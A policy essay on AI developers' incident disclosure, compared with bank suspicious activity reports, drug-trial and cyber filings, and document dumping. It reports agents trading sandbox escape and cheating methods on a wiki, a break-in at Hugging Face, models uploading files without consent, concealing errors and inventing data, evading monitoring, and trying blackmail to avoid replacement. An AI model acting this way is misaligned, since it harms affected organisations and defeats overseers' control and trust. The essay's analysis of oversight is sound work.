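SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes the strongest public evidence of when OpenAI found out. On 21 June, visitors using addresses on OpenAI's San Francisco network browsed the wiki as a person would, and the agents' posts stopped the next day. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had probably discovered the activity and shut it down. If they were right, OpenAI knew about the activity for about eleven weeks without saying anything publicly.

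OpenAI has not said when it learned of the incident. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Staff may have known in June and senior leaders only later. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, recounts that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't quite answer an allegation about executives.

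OpenAI says it had treated misalignment as a research matter, to be described in system cards and similar publications, whereas the Hugging Face break-in was a security breach. This explanation is plausible for the first weeks but less convincing after the break-in, when agents had again used a message board to share ways of cheating and getting online. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask whether OpenAI knew of any similar cases. Ryan said that OpenAI refused to answer.

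OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European Commission, which confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when it had received the report. If OpenAI reported the incident in June or July, it told a regulator promptly and withheld the news only from the public, but if it waited until September, it may have been responding to the press.

The delay may have mattered. If OpenAI had told officials or other developers on 22 June that its agents were trading sandbox escape methods, the warning would have come 19 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, though nobody can know whether it would have helped.

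### The six incidents of September

Twelve days after the wiki story broke, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and published its new reporting procedure. Fried and Sabin report that the oldest incident was fairly mild. In October 2025 and again in January, models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user, to get citations or image-search results. In a later case, models concealed mistakes and invented missing historical data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol.

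Publishing six cases at once gives each less attention than it might have had alone, and the new reporting procedure let OpenAI present them as a step towards openness. But any company that starts such a procedure has to clear a backlog, which would produce a similar batch. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI also published these cases before anyone outside the company had exposed them.

### Testing the innocent explanations

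Late detection explains much of the delay in reporting. Like BD, Anthropic already held the evidence of its incidents, but it did not notice the April ones for about three months. Its first search of 141,006 test runs missed the January incident because it left out some records that turned out to involve internet access. The company found that incident in August while preparing files for METR, according to its later alignment assessment. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

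A developer can reduce this kind of ignorance by searching more thoroughly. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. It searched more widely because of OpenAI's announcement. Late detection also can't explain why Google stayed silent after the end of July.

An unfinished investigation is a good reason to leave out details, but little in the record suggests that it justifies weeks of silence. Anthropic published in six days, said that its understanding might change, and revised its account when that happened. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in long before it understood what its agents were trying to do. Google confirmed its incidents weeks after Irregular had fixed the known problems.

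Developers also have a duty to the organisations their models broke into, because an early announcement could expose a weakness before the victim has repaired it, or identify a victim that would rather stay anonymous. To avoid this, Anthropic left out names and withheld most transcripts. It published three days after first contacting the victims, while still trying to reach one of them. A source quoted by Sabin said that the developers and Irregular, the testing company they shared, had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so they may also have needed time to work out who was responsible.

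The lack of an agreed standard, which OpenAI itself pointed to, best explains why it said nothing about its milder cases. This excuse is weaker for Google, because three competitors had disclosed the same problem by the end of August, giving Google clear examples to follow even without a rule.

### Which AI incidents come out late

The model of delay predicts that developers will disclose an incident sooner when outsiders are likely to discover it. The Hugging Face break-in fits, since the victim was already investigating when OpenAI came forward. The wiki incident fits less well, because the agents' posts were public from the start and some carried OpenAI's name. But hardly anyone read them for months, and public evidence speeds up disclosure only if someone is likely to find it and trace it to its source.

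The more severe incident, the Hugging Face break-in, emerged early and the file uploads emerged late, although the drug data might suggest that developers would hold back their worst news longest. Severe incidents usually leave more evidence with outsiders, so the chance of exposure may affect the timing of disclosure more than severity does. Developers may also search harder for serious problems or feel a stronger duty to report them.

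Firms that prefer not to disclose alone should also disclose in clusters, as AI developers did after 21 July. But that cluster would have appeared even if no developer had been waiting for a competitor to disclose first. Anthropic says it found its incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, and several of the other incidents were connected through a single testing company.

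Anthropic's first disclosure is the hardest to explain if firms simply have an incentive to wait. The victims had not complained, the law did not clearly require publication, and the news was embarrassing. Anthropic may have expected the story to leak once it had told Irregular and the victims, or it may have wanted to compare favourably with OpenAI. It may also have thought the public ought to know.

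## Over-reporting to avoid blame

Bigger fines for not filing, meant to prevent late and missing reports, can lead to defensive reporting, in which firms file reports of little value because the law punishes a missing report but not a useless one. American authorities have tried bigger fines with banks, and since at least 2005 they have complained that banks respond by reporting customers they hardly suspect. The extra reports can leave officials knowing less than before, because someone has to find the important reports among the rest.

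### Takáts's model of "crying wolf"

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) is the first formal analysis of money-laundering enforcement. Its model has one bank, one government and a transaction that may be money laundering.

1. The bank decides whether to pay a cost m to monitor the transaction. If it does, it sees a signal, high or low, that is right with probability δ.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, at a cost c.
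3. The government sees whether the bank filed and chooses how hard to investigate. More effort gives it a better chance of learning the truth.
4. If the government proves money laundering in a transaction that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank F. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

A bank can't fit everything it knows into a short form, so the government doesn't learn how strongly the bank suspected a transaction. The bank also can't prove afterwards what it saw. So when an unreported transaction turns out to be criminal, the government can't tell an honest misjudgement from carelessness and fines the bank either way.

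Even after a low signal, there is a small probability β₀ that the transaction is criminal. If the government uncovers the truth about unreported transactions with probability I₀, the bank keeps quiet about a low-signal transaction only as long as

β₀ × I₀ × F ≤ c.

When fines are very low, the bank would rather pay one occasionally than spend money on monitoring, so it reports nothing. With moderate fines, it monitors and reports the high-signal transactions, which is what the government wants. Once the fine F is so high that the inequality above no longer holds, the bank reports everything. The government then learns no more than it would from no reports and catches the same share of criminals. Society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank has paid for the monitoring and the paperwork.

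In the model, a government that cares more about a crime investigates it harder, which already raises the bank's chance of a fine. The fine should therefore be lower for more harmful crimes, to stop the bank from reporting everything. Takáts concluded that the Patriot Act, which raised fines after the September 2001 attacks, may have been intuitive but mistaken.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm looks at 1,000 events and can estimate how likely each one is to be bad:

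- 10 events are bad with probability 0.8
- 90 events are bad with probability 0.1
- 900 events are bad with probability 0.002

On average about 19 of the 1,000 are bad. Assume the authorities eventually find out about every bad event and fine the firm for each one it didn't report. The firm then reports an event whenever the probability that it is bad is greater than the filing cost divided by the fine. The agency that receives the reports has time to check 100 of them and picks them at random.

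| Fine, as a multiple of the filing cost | The firm files if the probability is above | Reports filed | Bad events among them | Bad events the agency finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 17 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 19 | 2 |

Under the highest fine, firms report every bad event, but the agency finds only about two of them. It would find about as many if it abolished reports and checked 100 events at random.

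The damage from over-reporting depends on how many reports the agency can check. An agency that could check all 1,000 would find all 19 bad events and would prefer the highest fine. The share of reports that are false alarms is a poor measure of over-reporting by itself, because it is 83% even at the best fine in the table.

### Lower fines and fees for filing

Takáts's simplest remedy is to lower the fine. In the example, any fine between 10 and 500 times the filing cost produces the ideal 100 reports, so regulators don't need to set it precisely.

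Lowering the fine doesn't always work, because the same fine also has to persuade the bank to monitor. In the model, a fine that does both jobs exists only if

m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) ÷ (1 − δ),

where α is the share of transactions that are criminal. If 2% are criminal and the signal is right 90% of the time, monitoring a transaction can cost at most 7.8 times as much as filing a report. When filing is cheaper than that, any fine big enough to make the bank look also makes it report everything it looks at.

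Takáts therefore suggested charging banks a fee for each report. A useless report makes every other report harder to find, and the fee would charge the bank for some of that harm. In the example with a fine of 1,000, a fee between 1 and 99 times the filing cost would bring the firm back to 100 reports. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to change behaviour. Takáts also proposed exempting banks that report well from fines for a period.

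It is hard to persuade people that firms should pay a fee to report possible crimes, and such a fee is risky where firms already want to hide information. Takáts treats banks as honest informants who would rather save money than protect criminals. But a fee would give firms that gain from silence another reason not to report.

### Bank reports since the 1990s

The early American evidence loosely fits the model. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects SARs, imposed fines of $0.1 million in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level.

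Prosecutions peaked two years before the Patriot Act and three years before FinCEN's first fines, which does not fit the theory well. Other penalties were already rising, but prosecutors could have had their own reasons to bring fewer cases. Takáts described the evidence as scattered and offered the remedies as suggestions for debate.

The number of SARs filed has kept growing. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), financial institutions filed 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025. The 2025 total is about 13,000 a day. Penalties have grown much faster, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in 2025.

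Nobody publishes a complete count of how many SARs are useful. The best-known figure comes from a Bank Policy Institute survey of 17 large banks, which received 16 million internal alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 SARs, about 4% of which led to a response from law enforcement. The institute represents banks, which would like to file less, and banks don't always hear when an investigator uses their reports. The true share is therefore probably higher, but it is hard to say by how much.

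Some of the harm falls on customers. Nearly 30% of the SARs in the survey were connected with a closed account. Takáts mentions that even Bob Dole, a former US Senate leader, was once the subject of a false report.

### The case for reports in bulk

Investigators often reply that a weak report can become valuable later. An officer investigating a suspect can search the database for the suspect's name and find a payment that meant nothing to the bank at the time. Guy Ficco, the head of criminal investigation at the US tax authority, calls the filings "essential puzzle pieces" (IRS, 2026).

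Officials made more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal year 2025. The tax investigators searched it in 94% of their cases. In 88.6% of the cases they opened, the main suspect appeared in at least one filing. But these filings include 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which banks must file for any cash transaction above $10,000, so suspects with cash businesses would probably appear even if no bank had found them suspicious.

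FinCEN also surveyed users of its search tool, and 91% of the roughly 1,400 who answered found the data valuable. FinCEN warned that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results. People who rarely find anything in the database may also be less likely to fill in a survey about it.

Only 11.7% of the tax investigators' new cases began with a filing, and about nine in ten of those began with a SAR. SARs therefore started roughly one investigation in ten, and far more often they supplied details for an investigation that had begun some other way. In Takáts's model, a report has value only as an alarm, so reports on everyone are useless. But investigators can still benefit from having those reports as a searchable archive.

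People who read the reports as they arrive are less enthusiastic. In Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026), Maisha Horton, a senior tax investigator in Atlanta, explains that investigators in large districts download thousands of SARs each month and must sort them quickly. "If everything is important, then nothing is important," Horton said. A written account of why the bank was suspicious helps most, but many reports give only a phrase such as "suspected money laundering". A fuller account would weaken Takáts's assumption that a report can't convey how worried the bank was. It would also take longer to write, which would make defensive filing less attractive.

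### What competition does to filing

Filing can rise for reasons other than fear of fines. *Dirty Money*, by Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, argues that some banks file more because they attract more criminals. In the paper's model, a bank chooses between a lax policy of reporting only the risky customers who look bad and a strict policy of also reporting those it can't assess. Criminals learn which banks are lax and move their business there. A lax bank reports a smaller share of its risky customers but has more of them, so it may file more reports in total.

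Their county-level data on American banks fit this account. Counties where a few banks held more of the deposits or branches, so that competition was weaker, had fewer SARs. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration went with a drop of 11% to 16%. Less profitable banks filed more SARs. To test whether profits were the cause, the researchers looked at banks that had received a windfall from shale gas in other states. These banks filed fewer SARs. The results held after they allowed for local crime, which they estimated from reports by casinos and money-transfer businesses.

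Gao and colleagues also tested whether banks file suspicious activity reports only to protect themselves. They reasoned that if so, the number of reports should not predict later violations. But banks that filed more reports were more likely to be caught breaking money-laundering rules afterwards.

This counts against the idea that SARs are pure noise, but it doesn't rule out defensive filing. A bank with many risky customers has more to fear from an inspector, so it may file many genuine reports and many useless ones. A bank that knows it is under investigation may also start filing heavily months or years before it is penalized. Either way, a regulator can't take a high count as proof that a firm is careful, or a low count as proof that it is safe.

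### American reforms in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 guidance, FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators told banks that they don't have to file a SAR merely because a transaction is close to $10,000. Banks also don't have to review the customer separately after filing to see whether the activity has continued, and they don't have to document a decision not to file.

The guidance changed no legal requirements, which suggests that part of the excess reporting came from misunderstanding. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and people came to treat the suggestion as a requirement. The guidance's answer on documentation also affects incentives, because filing can be quicker than writing a memo to justify each decision not to file. But dropping the memo leaves inspectors with less to examine when they ask why a bank didn't file.

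Regulators are also trying to make banks less afraid of punishment. Under a rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April, a bank with a properly established programme would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described these rules as proposals in late October.

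Takáts would probably approve of the direction, but the effect may be small. According to the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2026), FinCEN's director described much the same enforcement policy in 2014. Fines for serious cases also remain high. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, FinCEN's largest ever penalty against a broker-dealer. The latest SAR figures end in September 2025, before the guidance came out, so they can't show whether banks have started to file fewer reports.

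The proposal also encourages banks to use AI in their monitoring, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Better monitoring should help banks tell suspicious customers from innocent ones. But Takáts warned that technology that makes reports cheaper to file can lead to "crying wolf", and suggested raising fees to offset it. If the fine in the worked example is 100 times the filing cost and software cuts that cost to a tenth, the firm goes from 100 reports to 1,000 without any change in the law.

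### Drug trials and cyber incidents

A company that runs a drug trial must quickly tell the FDA and the participating doctors about any serious and unexpected reaction that it suspects the drug caused. Cancer patients are often very ill, so serious events are common in cancer trials whether or not the drug is to blame. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, Jarow and colleagues (2016) audited a random sample of 160 such reports sent to the FDA's cancer drug office and judged 22 (14%) to be informative.

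The FDA had already tried to fix the problem with a 2010 rule, which told companies to report an event only if there was evidence that the drug had caused it, and to analyse together the events that are common among such patients. The audit came after that change, so a clearer definition had not been enough. A company gets into far more trouble for leaving out a reaction that later proves real than for sending an uninformative report. Some companies may also have been slow to change procedures that other countries' regulators still expected.

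Some companies have also over-reported cyberattacks. Since December 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. Several companies used Item 1.05 for incidents that they had not found to be material. Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise did so in January 2024, stating that the attacks had not materially affected their operations.

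The companies may have filed to avoid blame, since a late filing can bring an SEC case or a shareholder lawsuit, while an unnecessary one carries little risk. They may also have wanted to be open while they were still investigating. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to use Item 8.01, which covers other events, for incidents that were immaterial or whose materiality they hadn't yet determined. Investors could then treat an Item 1.05 filing as a sign that something serious had happened. This remedy keeps the extra information without making serious incidents harder to spot, and it requires neither a lower fine nor a fee.

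### When AI developers would over-report

AI developers are likely to over-report to avoid blame when the law defines incidents broadly, punishes omissions heavily and makes reports very easy to file. The American state laws clearly meet only the last condition, since a report can consist of four short items.

Their definition of a critical safety incident excludes most events, and California's maximum fine is less than a hundredth of the UBS penalty.

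A $1 million fine could still cause over-reporting if paperwork were the only cost of a report. Suppose filing takes $10,000 of staff and lawyers' time and the state would certainly discover an omission. The developer would then minimize its expected costs by reporting any event with more than a 1% chance of qualifying. But unlike a bank's SAR, which concerns a customer's conduct, an AI developer's report is about its own model and may lead to an investigation or a lawsuit. If the developer expects those consequences to raise the total cost to $500,000, it would do better to report only events with more than a 50% chance of qualifying. The cyber filings show that companies sometimes over-report their own problems, though those companies risked shareholder lawsuits if they kept quiet.

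The European rules come closer to meeting all three conditions. They cover more kinds of incident, and the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. But companies must keep their reports up to date, so a casual filing creates more work. Filing doesn't guarantee protection either, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether developers are already filing too many.

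So far the public record in America looks much more like under-reporting. That could change if California adopts the wider incident reporting that the governor's office recommended in November 2026, especially if legislators also raise the fines.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

A leak in September 2026 gave some idea of how many reports a broad definition could produce. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Models had bypassed safeguards, escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites, set up message boards and tried to get around monitoring. Mills's unnamed sources said the total could grow well beyond that.

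The number is less alarming than it sounds, though it is hard to say how much less. It includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to make the model misbehave, and most of the episodes caused no known real-world harm. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test whose task was impossible without escaping. The companies carry out at least hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many episodes. The sources also did not give the number of serious episodes.

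These episodes show what officials might receive if the law required a report each time a model misbehaved. They are not an example of defensive reporting, because the companies were reviewing them internally and had made few of them public. Reading 30,000 reports at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. A well-funded office could read them all but could not investigate every case, so it would need some way to choose among them. A developer could also use the volume to hide a damaging report. Reporting mild episodes as periodic totals would avoid much of this.

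### Whether automated triage removes the problem

An agency could use AI to sort AI developers' reports. If software could rank the 1,000 reports in the worked example as well as the firm itself can, the agency would check the 100 ranked highest and again find 17 bad events. Over-reporting would then add little burden beyond the computing needed to sort the reports.

A less accurate tool recovers only part of this. Suppose it keeps 90% of the 100 reports worth checking and wrongly keeps 10% of the other 900. The agency is left with 180 reports, has time to check 100 of them, and finds about nine bad events. That is far better than two, but only half of what it would have found if the firm had filed selectively. Most of the loss comes from the 900 harmless events, because even a 10% error rate lets through 90 of them, as many as the reports worth checking that the tool keeps.

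Software also can't recover what a report leaves out. A developer has full logs of what its model did, while California asks for little more than a date and a short statement. Two reports of a sandbox escape could read almost identically even if one model stopped at once and the other went on to attack a company. Triage therefore works best inside the developer, but then the developer chooses what to pass on.

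Anthropic's search of its own test records in July shows that this can work, although the search missed one incident. The question was unusually clear because, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the company was looking specifically for models that had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed.

The episodes under review in September were more varied and took longer to sort. Mills reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Some of the episodes were attempts to get around monitoring, so the logs and alerts that an automated search depends on may be least reliable in the most important cases.

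## Hiding facts in long or vague documents

A firm can also hide an important fact within a single document by making the document very long, or so vague that the reader can't tell what happened. Document dumping means handing over so much material that the important part is hard to find.

Firms sometimes produce long documents for reasons other than hiding something. A bank that files weak suspicious activity reports to avoid blame doesn't care whether anyone reads them. To bury a fact deliberately, a firm must want its reader to miss it, and the reader must lack the time to read everything. Outsiders can usually tell whether the reader was short of time, but they generally need evidence from inside the firm to show that it wanted a particular fact missed, so accusations of burial are hard to prove.

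### Information capture

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (2010) described how a company can gain control over a regulation by sending the agency too much information. "Information capture" can occur when an American federal agency writes a technical rule:

1. The agency proposes a rule and invites comments. It must "consider" everything it receives, however long.
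2. A court may reverse the rule if the agency gave an inadequate answer to a significant comment. Companies therefore raise every point they might want to sue over, and the agency writes a longer rule to protect itself.
3. Groups that represent the public have less money and expertise. They can't keep up with the reading, so they drop out.
4. The agency now hears mostly from the industry, and nobody is left to point out the weak arguments.

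Wagner argued that the problem arises because senders lose nothing by taking up the reader's time. Courts limit the length of appeal briefs, which forces lawyers to choose their best points, but agencies set no such limit on comments. In the older idea of regulatory capture, companies win officials over with political contributions or the promise of jobs, whereas information capture works even on officials who are determined to resist. It can also happen when nobody intends it, so the length of a company's submissions is weak evidence of its motives.

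Wagner was mainly writing about pollution rules, and only part of the argument applies to incident reports. An official who receives a report from an AI developer doesn't have to answer every point in it and defend the answers in court. But reading the report still takes up the official's time, not the developer's.

### Goldman Sachs and the 2.5 billion pages

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the causes of the 2008 crisis. The commission had just over 50 staff, according to Mother Jones (2010), and had to report by 15 December 2010. In June it subpoenaed Goldman Sachs for documents and witnesses, some of which it had been seeking since January (ThinkAdvisor, *FCIC Subpoenas Goldman Sachs*, 2010).

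By then Goldman had begun producing other material, which the commission put at five terabytes, or 2.5 billion pages (Ellis 2010, *Goldman Sachs subpoenaed by crisis panel*). Fifty people each reading one page per second for eight hours a day would need almost seven years of working days to finish. The page count is probably too high, though, because it allows only about 2,000 characters' worth of data per page, which is reasonable for plain text but not for scans or spreadsheets.

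The commission's vice chairman, Bill Thomas, compared the staff's task to searching a haystack and said Goldman should "provide us with the needle", according to Newsday. The commission's leaders also accused the bank of trying to "run out the clock". Goldman's spokesman replied that the bank had been, and still was, committed to providing the requested information.

Truthout reports that Goldman supplied no index to what it sent and still appeared to have withheld some of what the commission wanted, while at least six other investment banks had answered the commission's requests for specific information. Goldman's lawyers may have sent so much because they were afraid to leave anything out, since the bank was already fighting shareholder lawsuits and a civil fraud case brought by the SEC. But that fear would have given them little reason to omit an index.

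The evidence that Goldman delayed and omitted documents is stronger than the evidence that it hid facts among them. In its formal notice, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) accused Goldman of failing to comply "in a timely manner" but didn't mention the number of documents. *US Investigators Tear Into Goldman Sachs* (Parmee, 2010) quotes another statement about missing documents and the "misleading nature" of what the bank had produced. None of these accounts identifies a damaging fact that Goldman had hidden among the documents. The commission responded with a narrower demand, which included seven named witnesses within ten days.

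In the best-documented drug cases, companies omitted facts rather than burying them in long documents. The mouse study of gadodiamide that lawyers discovered is one example. With Rezulin, a diabetes drug withdrawn in 2000 after scores of deaths linked to liver damage, the large volume of documents came later and helped to expose the drug's maker. Pfizer, which had bought the maker, gave "voluminous documents" to lawyers in more than 2,000 lawsuits. Judges' orders had kept many of these documents from the public, but the Los Angeles Times (2002) obtained copies and used them to describe how the maker had obscured the drug's risks. Unlike a small commission with a deadline, the lawyers had thousands of clients and good reason to keep reading.

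### An experiment on complexity

Court cases seldom show whether a firm made its disclosure complicated on purpose. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) studied this choice in a laboratory game in *Complex Disclosure*, as they had also done for the choice to stay silent. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could choose how complicated to make the report. The sender could give the number itself or as many as 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. A receiver then had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

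In theory, complex reporting should unravel just as silence does. If receivers assume that senders of complex reports have the lowest number, 1, every sender with a higher number does better by reporting simply.

The 294 participants in the main sessions played 30 rounds each and learned the secret number after every round. Still, fewer than half of the senders' reports contained five numbers or fewer. More than 72% of reports contained at least 15 numbers when the secret number was 1 or 2, while more than 72% contained five or fewer when it was 9 or 10.

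Complex reports led receivers to overestimate the secret number modestly. When reports contained at least 15 numbers, the secret number averaged 3.7 and receivers' guesses averaged 4.2.

The receivers understood the senders' motives. Their stated beliefs about how senders behaved implied a guess of about 2.5 for a highly complex report, which was lower than the true value. If they had judged the report by its length alone, they would have been too suspicious. Jin and colleagues concluded that receivers were overconfident in their arithmetic. In a test of four similar sums, 42% of participants thought they had got all four right, but only 34% had. The later journal version of *Complex Disclosure* is more cautious, stating in its abstract that either overconfidence or naivety about the senders could explain the mistakes.

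Repeated feedback had led players in earlier experiments towards full disclosure. Here, receivers got better at judging complex reports, but senders with low numbers kept using them until the end. An official who knows that long reports often contain bad news may therefore still miss it, especially if they are confident that they read the report properly.

### Warnings that investors missed

Professional readers with money at stake also miss things. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared the wording of American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with that of their earlier reports. It then calculated the return from buying shares in companies that had changed their wording little and betting against those that had changed it a lot.

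This strategy would have earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month over the following year, after adjusting for standard risk factors. Based only on changes in the section on risks, it would have earned about 1.9% a month, or more than 22% a year. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, but fell later when the bad news arrived in some other form.

Baxter, a maker of medical equipment, is one example. In its annual report for 2008, it warned that its Colleague infusion pumps might lead to "additional charges". In the next report, published in February 2010, it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price didn't react. About two months later, newspapers reported that the FDA was tightening its rules on such pumps, and then that Baxter had to recall its own. The shares fell more than 20% in the two weeks around the news.

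The average annual report grew about sixfold in length over the period, but the result remained after Cohen and colleagues controlled for length. They think investors failed to compare the new text with the old. Companies print last year's figures beside this year's but don't reprint last year's text for comparison.

The companies put the bad news in a public document, often in the section meant for it, and 86% of the changes were negative in tone. The study therefore doesn't show that they were hiding anything. Shareholders can sue over bad news that a company leaves out, so companies have a strong reason to include it somewhere but less reason to make it prominent.

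### General warnings about AI

A vague document can be as uninformative as a long one. The SEC requires listed companies to describe their most significant risks, and *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) cites an average of 13 pages on risk in recent Fortune 500 filings. A warning that AI systems "may" produce harmful results gives a company some protection from the accusation that it hid the danger, but investors can't tell from it whether the harm has already happened.

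Two studies compared such filings with public databases of AI incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, looked for each incident in the company's filings from the next 12 months. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used an easier test, checking whether the company's filings had ever mentioned that type of risk, before or after the incident.

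| | Chincholikar and Chawla | Allmendinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents studied | 307, from 2019 to 2026 | 1,901, from 2016 to 2026 |
| Company disclosed the incident itself | 4 (1.3%) | 33 (1.7%) |
| Filings contained general language on the risk | 278 (91%), of which 84 matched both the technology and the harm | About half mentioned the type of risk |
| Other findings | 3 more incidents appeared only through a legal consequence | Only 23 incidents (1%) led the company to revise its warning to refer specifically to the incident |

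In each study, companies rarely disclosed the incident itself. The results for general warnings differ mainly because Chincholikar and Chawla counted a warning if it mentioned either the technology or the harm, while Allmendinger and colleagues counted it only if it covered the same type of risk as the incident, out of 24 types. Even a match on the type of risk can be weak. In almost half of the valid matches that Allmendinger and colleagues checked, the warning was a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

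Companies have become more willing to name types of risk. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But when an incident involved a risk that the company had already warned about, the company left the passage unchanged 45% of the time and made only unspecific edits another 44%, so investors got more warnings but hardly any more information about the incidents.

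### The limit set by materiality

Most of these omissions were probably legal. A company has to disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it could cost. An incident that would cost $50 million is 5% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $1 billion, but only 0.01% for one that earns $500 billion. So the same harm to the public can be material for the smaller company but not for the larger one. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307 incidents.

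The few incidents that companies disclosed fit this explanation. Most involved large losses or formal legal proceedings, such as financial effects of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies were more likely to disclose more severe incidents, but with only seven substantive disclosures they could easily have missed a link.

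Materiality also affects which kinds of harm companies disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Customers can sue over a crash, but hardly anyone has a legal claim over damage to public debate. The gap was similar when the researchers compared different harms at the same companies, so it isn't simply due to differences between companies.

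One response is to change the definition. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI-specific risks to existing filings, modeled on the SEC's rule on cyber incidents. This would still exclude companies that don't file with the SEC. OpenAI was one of these, although it had more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

### How long system cards have become

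System cards have a wider audience and have grown quickly. Anthropic's had 43 pages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, about 120 for Claude Opus 4 three months later, and 244 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Much of this growth would have happened even if every developer wanted to be as clear as possible, because developers now test for more dangers and need to explain each test's method and limits.

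Research on financial reports suggests that length can help some readers and hurt others. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) notes that managers sometimes use complexity to obscure and sometimes to inform, and that investors differ in how much they can understand. A University of Alabama dissertation, *The long-term consequences of disclosure complexity on a firm's information environment*, found that outsiders were relatively better informed about firms with complex disclosures. Similarly, an expert can use an AI developer's long description of a test to judge whether the result means anything, but a legislator may read only the summary.

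A public document also has many readers, which makes it harder to hide a finding. Suppose a damaging finding fills one page of a 244-page card, and each reader has time for 60 pages chosen at random. Each reader has about a 25% chance of seeing the finding, but if ten people read independently, the chance that at least one sees it is 94%. Rival developers are especially capable readers. Wagner proposed using competition between companies in a similar way, by rewarding a company for finding gaps in how the rules cover its rivals.

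The Claude Opus 4 card fits this account. Its alignment section reported that in a fictional test, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Journalists wrote about it the day the card came out. The later Claude Opus 5.5 card also gave a rate of sandbox escape attempts that was specific enough for readers to use. Neither finding was prominently placed, but a company that wanted to hide them could have described them much more vaguely.

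The best sign that a developer has buried a serious result in a system card would be that it appears deep in the text but not in the summary or launch announcement. Even then, the developer may have thought the result was minor. The complaint about Mythos Preview was instead that a prominent claim in the launch posts was missing from the long card.

### Whether AI readers defeat the tactic

AI has greatly reduced the work of reading long documents. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify more than 17,000 passages from 18,229 filings. On a sample of 100 passages, its agreement with a human coder was 0.89, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A computer could also have instantly added up the 20 numbers in the laboratory game.

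Even Goldman's five terabytes might now be manageable. At 2,000 characters per page, that is 2.5 billion pages, or about 1.25 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). A model could read all of it for about $1.25 million, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, and a keyword search could lower that cost by first removing most of the material.

An AI reader works best when the official knows what to look for. Allmendinger and colleagues gave their models a written codebook and a fixed list of risk types, so their result doesn't show how well a model would notice a danger that nobody thought to list. No reader, human or AI, can recover a fact that a vague sentence leaves out. A developer could also test drafts on the same models and keep the wording that leads them to miss a risk.

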